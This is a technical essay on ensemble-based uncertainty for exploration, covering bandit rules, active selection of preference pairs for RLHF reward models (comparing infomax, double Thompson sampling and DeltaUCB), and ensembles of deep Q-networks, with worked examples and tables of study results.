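Ensemble sampling has no β in its formula, but an engineer still has to choose the scale of the members' random perturbations, which also controls how much the method explores. The worst-case proofs for Thompson sampling in linear bandits multiply the posterior's standard deviation by a factor that grows like √d for d features, and Janz and colleagues scale the noise of ensemble members in a similar way. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati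 and colleagues, 2026) describes this widening as discounting the data. It raises the likelihood to a power α below 1, so that each observation counts as only a fraction of one. With α = 1/2, arm A of the two-arm example has 4.5 effective pulls instead of nine, and its standard deviation rises from 0.32 to 0.43. The paper's regret guarantee requires α to shrink like 1/d.

### What one spread per action leaves out

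Suppose three ensemble members assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to response a, and 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9 to response b. The rewards for each response have a spread of 1, but every member rates response a 0.1 higher than response b. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every member therefore gives response a the same 52.5% chance of winning a comparison.

An agent that keeps only a mean and a spread for each response can't detect this. At β = 1, its interval is 1 to 3 for a and 0.9 to 2.9 for b. Together these intervals form a box like the earlier one, with two quantities instead of 100. The highest value for a minus the lowest for b is 2.1, and the lowest for a minus the highest for b is −1.9. The probability that a wins is therefore bounded between 13% and 89%, even though the variance of the members' probabilities is zero.

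If we reverse b's predictions, so that the three members give it 2.9, 1.9 and 0.9, the means, spreads and bounds stay the same. But the members' probabilities are now 13%, 52.5% and 89%, so the wide bounds reflect a real disagreement. The agent would learn a lot from a comparison between a and b in this case, but almost nothing in the first.

How much this matters depends on the rule. Optimism picks a in both cases, since a scores 3.0 and b scores 2.9. Ensemble sampling keeps each member's predictions together, so it always picks a in the first case but picks b a third of the time in the second. The loss is most serious for an agent that chooses pairs to compare. For example, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes DELTAUCB, a rule that selects the pair with the highest upper bound on the probability that one response beats the other. If an engineer builds that bound from separate intervals,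 the first pair looks as promising as the second.

The training penalty in *RewardUQ* removes shared variation that only reflects the overall level of the rewards. But responses can also share real uncertainty. If a and b both contain a joke, the members may disagree about whether people like jokes. A third response without a joke might get a reward of 2 from every member, so that a's chance of beating it is 27%, 50% or 73%, depending on the member. That disagreement is worth resolving, and shifting all of a member's rewards by the same amount would not remove it. The agent has to compute each member's difference or probability before taking the spread across members.

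Dwaracherla and colleagues make the same point about predictions in general, arguing that better joint predictions should in theory lead to better sequential decisions. Storing all M predictions for each candidate keeps the joint information and adds little overhead, since the agent has to compute them anyway.

### Learning which member to follow

Ensemble sampling normally selects each member with equal probability. *Bayesian Ensemble for Sequential Decision-Making* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of member as a separate bandit problem and updates the selection probabilities from the resulting rewards.

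A summary of *Bayesian Ensemble for Sequential Decision-Making* on the website Papernotes describes the version for rewards of 0 or 1. Each member has a Beta distribution for its success rate, starting at Beta(1, 1). In each round the agent draws a number from every member's distribution, follows the member with the highest draw, and adds the result to that member's count of successes or failures. The members continue training as usual. On artificial bandit problems, this reduced the regret of an ensemble with random prior functions by 37% with 2 input dimensions and 42% with 50. The reduction was only 8.7% on a problem built from real mushroom data. The extra computation was negligible.

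Unequal weights could in principle correct an ensemble whose members don't represent the posterior in the right proportions. But Bayes' rule would weight a member by how well it predicts the rewards, whereas this method weights it by how much reward its choices earn. A member that predicts badly but happens to favour a good action gains weight. The method also uses the rewards twice, to train the members and to choose among them, which could make the agent settle on an action too early. And because the members keep changing, a member's early successes are weak evidence about its current predictions. The method is better understood as a way to improve decisions with a given ensemble than as a closer approximation to the posterior, and its weights would not necessarily improve the spread that an optimistic agent uses.

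## Choosing which comparisons to ask people to judge

Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons, and people need a long time to make enough of them. Gleave and Irving (2022) calculate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that, at five minutes a pair, one person would need about four years of full-time work to judge 100,000 pairs of summaries. An ensemble can save some of this time by selecting which pairs to ask about.

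For each prompt, a language model writes several candidate responses, and every ensemble member predicts a reward for each. A selection rule uses these predictions to pick two responses, and a judge says which is better. The members train on this judgment before the next round.

Scoring every pair takes little computation. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, but each ensemble member predicts only 16 rewards, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns their differences into 120 preference probabilities.

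### Early results with video clips and summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players using human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Their reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own resample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, had each network predict which clip the judge would prefer, and kept the pairs for which the networks' predictions varied most.

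A pair of clips can have high variance in the estimated reward difference but low variance in the predicted preference. Suppose three members estimate the reward difference between two clips at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and between two other clips at 3, 4 and 5. The estimates have a spread of 0.5 for the first pair and 1 for the second. But the preference probabilities are 38%, 50% and 62% for the first pair and 95%, 98% and 99% for the second, so their spreads are 0.12 and 0.02. The rule selects the first pair, where the members disagree about which clip is better, over the second, where they disagree only about how much better one clip is.

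Christiano and colleagues compared this rule with random queries, using 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. They report that the rule made performance worse in some tasks and call it "a crude approximation". Gleave and Irving interpret the results as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. The answers in this test came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so noisy judgments can't explain the failures. The small ensemble may have contributed, since a spread estimated from three members has a relative error of about 50%.

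The timing of the queries had a clearer effect. Agents did poorly if they received all their comparisons at the start of training, because their behaviour then changed and the reward model had no data on the new behaviour. In the game Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys.

Gleave and Irving tested three rules for choosing comparisons on language models, and none did significantly better than random selection over five training runs. The rules selected pairs by ensemble variance, by Thompson sampling, or by how close the predicted probability was to one half. The experiment used about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that people had already judged. At each step, the program drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the judgment for the one the rule rated most informative, until it had 4,096 judgments.

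A probability near one half can reflect noise in people's answers, which in this data set varied greatly between pairs and was often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty. Ensemble variance didn't help, although it should avoid this problem. To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the data and treated its probabilities as the truth for an ensemble trained on fewer comparisons. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was at most 0.36. Larger ensembles and larger models raised it modestly.

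The ensemble members may have been too similar, as explained in the section on misreported spread. Gleave and Irving also point out that selecting from existing pairs may understate the benefit, because newly written pairs could be more informative.

### Looking for the best response

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, selected pairs from newly written responses and found large gains. For each prompt, the language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses. The reward model was an epistemic neural network in its simplest form, an ensemble of ten small heads on Gemini Nano's frozen features, with a penalty pulling each head toward its random starting weights. They compared four rules:

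- Passive exploration takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high predicted reward and uses no uncertainty estimate.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted preference has the highest variance across members.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two members at random and takes the favourite response of each, drawing again if they have the same favourite.

The earlier example with responses C, D and E shows how the last two rules differ. Five members rate C at about 0.60, D between 0.30 and 0.80, and E between −2.0 and 0.0. Infomax chooses C and E because the members' predictions of C's chance of winning range from 64% to 93%. But every member ranks C above E, so the answer is unlikely to change which response the agent ranks first. Double Thompson sampling chooses C and D because they are the only responses that any member ranks first. It does so even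 though the predictions of C's chance of beating D range only from 45% to 57%.

The judge was a reward model based on Gemini Pro, a much larger model than Gemini Nano, and trained on real human comparisons. It chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so when it judged the same pair of responses twice, its choices agreed only about 62% of the time on average. To measure performance, Dwaracherla and colleagues had each trained reward model choose the best of 100 Gemini Nano responses to each new prompt. They then used the judge to calculate the probability that it would prefer the chosen response to a single ordinary one.

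Double Thompson sampling performed best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000 comparisons. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept gathering information that didn't help identify good responses.

Boltzmann exploration was the best of the tested rules that don't use uncertainty estimates, and double Thompson sampling clearly beat it. For one prompt, the two rules settled on different responses, and the judge preferred the one from double Thompson sampling 57.5% of the time. The double Thompson sampling agent's ensemble had also favoured the wrong response at some points during training, but its interval of two standard deviations still included probabilities above one half that the better response would be preferred. Its prediction later recovered, while the Boltzmann agent's did not.

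### Fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000

The 2024 study left Gemini Nano unchanged, but Asghari and colleagues also updated the language model as comparisons came in. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on comparisons and then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. They compared four versions of RLHF, all starting from the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma model.

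| Version | Model that writes the responses | Pair that the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Random |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 comparisons | Random two of 16 responses |
| Exploration | The current model, updated after every 64 comparisons | Highest-variance pair of 16 responses |

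The exploration version uses the ensemble of 100 heads with random prior functions and selects pairs by infomax. For one prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer, so asking people to compare them would have been pointless. The heads had not yet learned from any comparisons, so their disagreement came only from their random weights and the differences between the responses' features.

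On 1,000 new prompts, Asghari and colleagues measured the win rate, which is the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model's response to the original model's. The exploration version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

This tenfold saving combines the effects of online training and exploration. Online training with random pairs already did much better than offline training, because the judge saw responses from the improving model. It also needed a change to the training signal. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by reinforcing each response in proportion to

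p − ½ + ε,

where p is the predicted probability that it beats the other response in its pair and ε is a small positive constant.

The difference between the last two versions shows the effect of exploration. They select pairs differently, and the exploration version also has larger reward heads, but larger heads didn't improve the other versions. Asghari and colleagues plot both win rates and attribute enormous gains to both online training and exploration. The tenfold figure compares exploration with offline training, so the ensemble accounts for only part of it.

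The study also leaves open whether infomax was the best rule, because none of the four versions used double Thompson sampling, which had beaten infomax in 2024. Infomax may waste fewer questions here, because the candidates come from an improving model and should include fewer poor responses.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback judged all of these pairs instead of people, and it also determined the win rates. The comparison between versions is fair, since they all had the same judge, but human judges might be less consistent or value different things.

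### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that exploration with one million comparisons would match offline training with one billion, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate after n comparisons with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

using separate values of a and b for exploration and offline training. One billion comparisons is 5,000 times the number of training prompts they had.

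Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of n, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two b values minus one. For the saving to rise from 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at one million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at one million would be about 230, so a modest error in the fit changes the projection a lot.

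The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. In the 2024 study, every rule's performance appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. The projection would fail if the same happened here, but the tenfold saving doesn't depend on this assumption because it comes from measured win rates.

### Selecting pairs for a data set

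*ActiveUltraFeedback* uses an ensemble to build a data set of comparisons for training other models. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 61,000 prompts. The reward model had 20 heads on a frozen backbone with four billion parameters. As in *RewardUQ*, each response had the bounds m ± βs, where m and s are the mean and spread of the heads' scores. Here β was 1 or 2.

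DeltaUCB, one of the study's two new rules, selects the pair with the highest upper bound on the probability that one response beats the other. To do this, it maximises

(m₁ + βs₁) − (m₂ − βs₂).

The two parts can be maximised separately. DeltaUCB therefore selects the response with the highest mean plus β times the spread, as an optimistic bandit agent would, and pairs it with the response that has the lowest mean minus β times the spread, unless both are the same response.

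With β = 1, it would choose D and E in the five-member example, because D has the highest upper bound (0.74) and E has the lowest lower bound (−1.76). The study's second new rule, a reversed form of double Thompson sampling, draws a random reward for each response between its bounds and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest.

The study also tested a rule called InfoMax, which differs from the infomax rule in the Google DeepMind studies. It selects the pair with the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds on the preference probability, calculated from the separate bounds of the two responses. In the example it selects D and E, because D's chance of winning lies between 65% and 92%, the widest gap of any pair. Variance across ensemble members is highest for C and E instead, because it accounts for the fact that members that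 rate D highly also rate E highly. Separate bounds ignore this correlation.

A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, judged the responses by scoring each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. The researchers then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on each finished data set and measured its mean gain on four benchmarks, which they call downstream performance, from a starting score of 0.506. Separately, they trained the same starting model as a reward model on each data set and measured its gain on RewardBench 2 from a starting score of 0.290.

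| Rule | Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response | Mean downstream gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Reversed double Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
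| Large and small Qwen 3 models | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Both new rules led to far better downstream performance than random pairs, while InfoMax and double Thompson sampling led to worse performance. A language model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either new rule outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

### Good responses and useful pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* explains these results by noting that the best responses don't always make the most useful pair. Double Thompson sampling found good responses, with average judge scores of 4.86 for the preferred ones and 4.58 for the rejected ones. But a language model learns little from comparing two strong, nearly equal responses. InfoMax mostly selected small, older models because their scores were erratic, while large models almost always scored well. Its pairs also had a small score gap, about 0.5 points, compared with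 2.6 for DeltaUCB's pairs.

The way the language model trained makes this explanation plausible. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(λ(Δ₁ − Δ₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, λ is a constant, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses since training began. Both changes are zero at the start, so every pair initially has the same weight, however large the difference in quality. If two responses are almost equally good, the model still learns to favour one over the other, and much of what it picks up may be irrelevant.

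A pair can therefore be useful for training even if judging it yields little information. In the five-member example, the members give D an average 81% chance of beating E, so the judge's answer would be fairly predictable. The pair could still be valuable for DPO because it contrasts a good response with a bad one.

Other training methods were less sensitive than DPO to the choice of pairs. With random pairs, the mean downstream gain rose from 0.046 under DPO to 0.123 under IPO, another method that trains directly on comparisons. Double Thompson sampling also did much better under IPO and a third method, SimPO, but it needed a large data set. The new rules remained among the best under both methods and needed far fewer pairs.

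The benefit for reward models is less certain. When the researchers repeated the DeltaUCB procedure with five random seeds, the average gains were 0.101 downstream and 0.282 on RewardBench 2. The downstream gain is still well above that of random pairs, but the RewardBench 2 gain is almost the same as theirs. The researchers had tuned the settings separately for the two measures, which may account for part of the drop. In the main comparison, DeltaUCB beat random pairs on RewardBench 2 with all four sets of prompts, by 0.023 to 0.061, and the researchers consider a difference of 0.02 significant.

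One benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, also dominates the downstream average. Without it, the mean gains are 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.016 for InfoMax. The order stays the same, but DeltaUCB's lead over random pairs shrinks from 0.074 to 0.031.

These results don't establish how much the ensemble's spread contributed. Pairing the best and worst of all 30 responses uses no uncertainty estimate, and it did about as well as DeltaUCB, though the judge had to score every response. Setting β to zero and pairing the responses with the highest and lowest mean predictions would require less judging, but none of the study's nine rules does this. The backbone was already a strong reward model, so its mean predictions alone might have found most of the large gaps.

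### Why infomax succeeded in one study and failed in the other

Asghari and colleagues report a large benefit from asking about the most uncertain pair, but a similar rule did worse than random selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Gemma experiment | Data set from 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Improve one language model during data collection | Collect pairs for training other models |
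| Candidates | 16 responses from the current model | One response from each of 30 models |
| Measure of uncertainty | Variance of the preference probability across members | Gap between bounds computed separately for each response |
| Ensemble | 100 heads with random prior functions on a backbone that keeps training | 20 heads on a frozen backbone |
| Main baseline | Offline training on random pairs | Random pairs and fixed selection rules |
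| Judge | Chooses at random according to preference probabilities | Always prefers the higher score |
| Use of the answers | Train a reward model, which then guides the language model | Train a language model with DPO, or a separate reward model |
| Test | Win rate according to the same judge | Standard benchmarks |

How the answers are used could explain much of the difference. In the Gemma experiment, the judge sees the pair with the most disagreement, but the language model also trains on other pairs, including the one with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the 16 responses. One pair can therefore provide information for the reward model while another provides contrast for the language model, whereas with DPO the same pair has to do both.

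The RewardBench 2 results offer limited support for this. InfoMax beat random pairs on three of the four sets of prompts, by 0.019 to 0.031, and lost by 0.054 on the fourth. On the downstream benchmarks, it lost on all four sets. The RewardBench 2 gains are also small compared with the saving in the Gemma experiment.

The pool of candidates may also be a cause. With 30 models of very different quality, an uncertainty rule can use most of its questions on erratic weak models. This is less of a problem with sixteen responses from one model. The measure of uncertainty could also matter, as could the frozen backbone, which can limit the quality of the bounds. Neither study changed these features one at a time with infomax, so the evidence doesn't show which matters most.

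The contrast also looks larger than it is because the baselines differ. *ActiveUltraFeedback* compares InfoMax with random pairs from the same fixed pool, while the tenfold saving in the Gemma experiment also includes the benefit of online training.

Double Thompson sampling also had mixed results. It was the best rule in the 2024 study but did worse than random pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, even for training reward models. In the 2024 study, the reward model only had to find the best of 100 responses from one language model. RewardBench 2 tests reward models on a wider range of tasks, including factuality, mathematics and safety. A reward model trained mostly on comparisons between strong responses could do well at the 2024 task and poorly on RewardBench 2.

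### Selecting pairs without an ensemble

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) used a Laplace approximation for the last layer of the reward model. That layer has about 512 parameters, so its curvature matrix takes only about one megabyte. Their agent draws a reward function from the approximate posterior and takes the best response under it. It then chooses a rival using a weighted mix of two scores, one that is higher for stronger responses and one that is higher when the outcome of the comparison is more uncertain. Setting the weight α to 0 uses only the uncertainty score, and setting it to 1 uses only the strength score.

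They tested this on a 70-million-parameter language model, using another reward model as the judge, and measured how often the trained reward model predicted the judge's preference on new pairs.

| Selection | Accuracy after 1,400 comparisons | Accuracy after 3,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.561 | 0.549 |
| Laplace, α = 0 | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| Laplace, α = 0.5 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| Laplace, α = 1 | 0.593 | 0.635 |

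Every Laplace version beat random pairs. The best α is harder to determine, because the differences at 1,400 comparisons are tiny and the results at 3,500 come from a single run. Accuracy with random pairs fell slightly with more data, which suggests considerable noise. Cercola and colleagues describe ensembles as resource-intensive but didn't test one, so the results don't show whether an ensemble or the Laplace method selects better pairs.

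Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, did compare their method with an ensemble. Preference EKF keeps a normal distribution over a small number of directions in the network's parameter space. The network's parameters are

θ = Az + θ⋆,

where θ⋆ is the result of a short initial training run, z is a vector of 200 numbers, and A is a fixed matrix that converts z into changes to all the parameters. The columns of A come from the main directions in which the parameters moved during the initial run. The reward networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. The connections between those layers alone have over 4,000 parameters, whose full covariance matrix would have over 17 million entries. The covariance of z has 40,000.

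After each comparison, an extended Kalman filter updates the mean μ and covariance Σ of z. The filter approximates the predicted preference probability p by a linear function of z with gradient h. If y is 1 or 0 depending on the answer, and V is the assumed noise variance, the update is

k = Σh / (hᵀΣh + V), μ ← μ + k(y − p), Σ ← Σ − k hᵀΣ.

We can check this on the earlier example, which has one comparison, an N(0, 1) prior on the reward difference, and a teacher who prefers response a. At the start, p = 0.5 and h = 0.25. With V = 0.25, k is 0.8, which gives a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.89. The exact values are 0.41 and 0.91. The filter needs to process each answer only once. To select the next query, the agent draws many vectors z and treats the resulting networks like ensemble members.

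Zhou and Biyik selected queries by information gain instead of variance. Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the uncertainty, in bits, about an answer with probability p. The information gain is H of the average prediction minus the average H of the members' individual predictions. If every member predicts one half, the gain is zero, because the uncertainty is all noise. For the two pairs of clips in the earlier example, the information gains are 0.029 and 0.009 bits, which differ by a factor of about 3, while the variances differ by a factor of 34. Both rules prefer the first pair, but the variance rule undervalues comparisons with a likely winner.

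They compared Preference EKF with an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation and Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer. The test covered 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, and a program generated noisy answers from the true rewards. Averaged over the tasks, Preference EKF predicted new preferences at least as well as every other method. It trained about 5 times faster than the ensemble and over 40 times faster than the Markov chain method, mostly because it didn't retrain on old answers.

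The ensemble had only five members while the other methods drew 100 samples, but when Zhou and Biyik limited every method to five, Preference EKF still did best. In a test on one task, Preference EKF had the lowest calibration error, while the ensemble had a slightly better Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities. Information gain was the only selection rule with which all five methods did at least as well as with random queries, so selecting by disagreement did worse than random for at least one method. Christiano and colleagues had found the same in some of their tasks.

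Agents trained with the better reward models performed about as well as agents trained with the others. When the comparisons came from many human annotators instead of a program, none of the methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the annotators' preferences, which a single normal distribution can't represent.

They didn't test it on large language models and say it is unclear whether the method would work on them. For a reward model with nine billion parameters, the matrix A alone would take about 7 terabytes at 4 bytes per entry. An engineer could apply the filter to a small head instead, but the filter would then depend on the frozen backbone as much as an ensemble of heads does.

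## Exploration when actions have delayed effects

In a bandit, an action affects only the reward the agent receives in that round. In a maze or a video game, each action also changes the agent's situation, called its state, and therefore the rewards it can earn later. The agent then needs to estimate an action's Q-value Q(s, a), the expected total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A reward k steps ahead usually counts only γᵏ times its size, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation

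Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. For example, if an action pays nothing but leads to a state whose best action is worth 10, its Q-value with γ = 0.9 is 9.

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network on this equation. After each step, it moves the prediction for Q(s, a) toward a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which contains the network's own prediction for the next state. An ensemble of such networks gives a mean and a spread for every action in every state. The agent can add β times the spread to the mean as before, provided the spread measures uncertainty about all future rewards and not just the next one.

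### An action that reveals nothing by itself

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a chain of seven states. The agent starts in the middle and takes three steps, each to the left or right. It knows that the left end gives a small reward and that the states in between give none, but it doesn't know the reward at the right end. To find out, it must take all three steps to the right. The first of these reveals nothing new, so a bonus for uncertainty about the next reward gives the agent no reason to take it.

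Suppose the left end gives a reward of 0.1, rewards are not discounted, and five ensemble members predict rewards of −1.5, −0.9, −0.6, −0.3 and 0.3 for the right end. A member's Q-value for the first step right is the larger of its prediction and zero, because an agent that expects a penalty can still turn back. Four members therefore give this step a value of 0, and one gives it 0.3.

| Choice | Mean | Spread | Score with β = 0.5 | Score with β = 1 |
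|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step: right | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| First step: left | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Last step: on to the right end | −0.60 | 0.67 | −0.26 | 0.07 |
| Last step: turn back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1, the agent walks to the right end and learns the reward there. With β = 0.5, it sets out to the right but turns back just before the end. It gives up the reward of 0.1 without learning anything, so it repeats this mistake in every later episode. With β = 0.1, it always goes left.

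With ensemble sampling, the agent avoids turning back if it follows one member for the whole episode. In 20% of episodes it follows the optimistic member and reaches the right end. If it picked a new member at every step, it would reach the right end in at most 4% of episodes, because the first and last steps would both require the optimistic member. Random steps reach it in 12.5% of episodes. If the right end were 20 steps away, random steps would reach it in about one in a million episodes, while following one member would still reach it in 20%.

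Bootstrapped DQN applies this idea to deep Q-learning. It has several heads on a shared network, ten in the main experiments, and follows one randomly picked head per episode. Osband and colleagues compared it on chains of N states with exploration that doesn't plan ahead to learn, which needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, or over 500,000 for 30 states. Of the methods they tested, each for 2,000 episodes, only Bootstrapped DQN coped well with long chains. It failed when they changed it to pick a new head at every step or to follow the majority vote of the heads.

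On 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human performance 30% faster on average than ordinary deep Q-learning, though their peak scores were roughly similar. Many of these games give small rewards along the path to success, so learning them doesn't require much planning.

### Mean plus spread for Q-values

Chen and colleagues replaced the random choice of head with the upper confidence bound. They began with the exact Bayesian update. An environment has a transition function P, which gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The optimal Q-values and P together determine the rewards, so a posterior over the pair (Q, P) covers everything the agent needs to learn. After one step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the posterior is

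p(Q, P | step) ∝ p(Q, P) · P(s′ | s, a) · 1[Q(s, a) = r + γ E max Q(s″, a″)],

where the expectation is over next states s″ drawn from P. The first factor is the prior, and the second favours transition functions that made the observed next state likely. The third rules out every pair that violates the Bellman equation for this step. The formula assumes that the states and actions in the data come from a fixed distribution, which isn't true of an exploring agent.

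There are far too many possible pairs (Q, P) to compute this posterior, so Chen and colleagues approximate it in four steps:

1. They represent the prior over Q by M networks with independent starting weights.
2. They update each network to a single Q-function with high posterior probability instead of keeping a distribution. Since that probability is hard to maximise, they maximise a lower bound on it, which amounts to minimising the squared error in the Bellman equation, averaged over the plausible transition functions.
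3. They replace this average with the one next state that the agent actually observed.
4. They average the error over a batch of past steps instead of using only the latest one.

The result is the ordinary Q-learning loss for each member k:

(Q_k(s, a) − r − γ max Q_k(s′, a′))².

This derivation shows why each member should satisfy the Bellman equation, but not why the spread of the members should equal posterior uncertainty. The lower bound in the second step is zero unless one value of Q(s, a) satisfies the equation under every plausible transition function. The bound is therefore uninformative when the agent is unsure where an action leads and the plausible destinations differ in value, which is often when exploration matters. The final loss also has no perturbed rewards or random priors. As in Bootstrapped DQN's Atari experiments, all the members trained on the same data and differed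 only in their starting weights.

The agent has ten heads and takes the action with the highest mean plus β times the spread, where β = 0.1. Chen and colleagues trained it on 49 Atari games for 40 million frames each, with two trials per game. They compared it with Bootstrapped DQN, a single network trained with the standard Double DQN method, and an agent that follows the majority vote of the ten heads.

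| Method | Highest score, out of 49 games | Highest score, out of 5 sparse-reward games |
|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 7 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 9 | 2 |
| Mean plus 0.1 × spread | 30 | 2 |

The other two games were ties. The comparison with majority voting is the most informative because the two agents train their networks in the same way and differ in how they choose actions. The optimistic agent scored higher in 35 of the 49 games. With only two trials per game, a small difference in a single game is weak evidence, but higher scores in 35 games would be unlikely if the two rules were equally good.

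The evidence is much weaker for games with sparse rewards, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores. The optimistic agent and majority voting each did best in two of the five games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the optimistic agent scored 4, the same as Double DQN. An agent with a bonus based on how often it had visited similar states scored 142.5, though it trained for 200 million frames. The optimistic agent's gains in other games could come from better choices among actions it already knew fairly well. Also, β = 0.1 may be too small for long detours like the one in the chain.

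### How targets carry uncertainty backwards

In the chain, the members disagree about the reward at the right end, and this disagreement has to reach the first step through the targets to affect the agent's choice there. The optimistic member predicts 0.3 for the last step, so its target for the step before is also 0.3, and so on back to the first step. The other four members' targets are all zero.

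This works only if each member uses its own predictions in its target. Many algorithms give all members one shared target, which makes training more stable. Suppose the shared target uses the members' mean prediction. The mean for the last step right is −0.6, which is worse than turning back, so every member learns a value of 0 for the earlier steps, and the optimistic member's 0.3 is lost. The spread for the first step is then zero, so the agent goes left for any β.

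Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, analysed this difference for infinitely wide networks that learn the values of a fixed policy, a rule that determines the action in each state. Let δ_k(s) be the amount by which member k would deviate from the mean at state s if all members had trained on the same targets. In the simplest case, where the data cover most of the states on the policy's path, the deviation with separate targets is

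δ_k(s) + γ δ_k(s′) + γ² δ_k(s″) + …,

where s′ and s″ are the next states on the path. With a shared target, it is only δ_k(s), however long the members train. For example, if the members agree everywhere except at a state three steps ahead, where their spread is 0.5, separate targets with γ = 0.9 give a spread of 0.9³ × 0.5 = 0.36 now. A shared target gives a spread of 0.

A shared target can still pass uncertainty back to earlier states if it includes the bonus, because the mean then becomes optimistic. But this adds up the standard deviations of different states instead of taking the standard deviation of their sum, which causes the same problem as the box of separate intervals in the earlier example with 100 states.

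Ghasemipour and colleagues found a more serious problem. In a neural network, raising the prediction for one state can lower it for another, so the later terms can have negative weights. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.2 at the current state and 0.5 at a later one with weight −0.6. The sum is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, but a real standard deviation can't be negative. They studied agents that subtract the spread to stay cautious, so a negative value turns the penalty into a bonus. This happened for at least one state in 221 of 1,000 simulated data sets with linear models. The same algebra implies that, for an exploring agent, a bonus in a shared target can become a penalty on an unfamiliar action.

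They also tested separate targets on a small problem where the correct answer is clear. The states are positions between −1 and 1, and the policy always moves right by 0.1 toward a reward near 1. They removed all data from the middle third. An agent starting on the left must cross this gap, so the values of states on the left should be uncertain even where there is plenty of data, while values to the right of the gap should be nearly certain. An ensemble of 64 networks with separate targets showed this pattern.

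The same pattern disappeared in very wide networks under the parameterisation the theory assumes, but persisted under one that lets wide networks keep learning new features. So the infinite-width theory explains how separate targets pass uncertainty back, but it doesn't predict the size of the spread in practical networks.

On harder benchmarks, the agents used a fixed set of recorded data to learn to move a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. With 64 networks and separate targets, they scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two tasks in the largest maze, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6 and 47.5. Agents with shared pessimistic targets failed completely, although their code differed in only two lines. Neither kind of agent could explore, and both used the spread as a penalty, so the results are only indirect evidence about exploration. But whether the spread is used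 as a penalty or to guide exploration, it has to reflect uncertainty about distant states.

Ensembles that shared all but the last layer were very unreliable on the mazes and failed for most settings. This is a reason for caution about the shared networks in Bootstrapped DQN and Chen and colleagues' agent. But with 64 members, separate networks trained at only 11% of the speed of a single network, compared with 88% for heads on a shared network.

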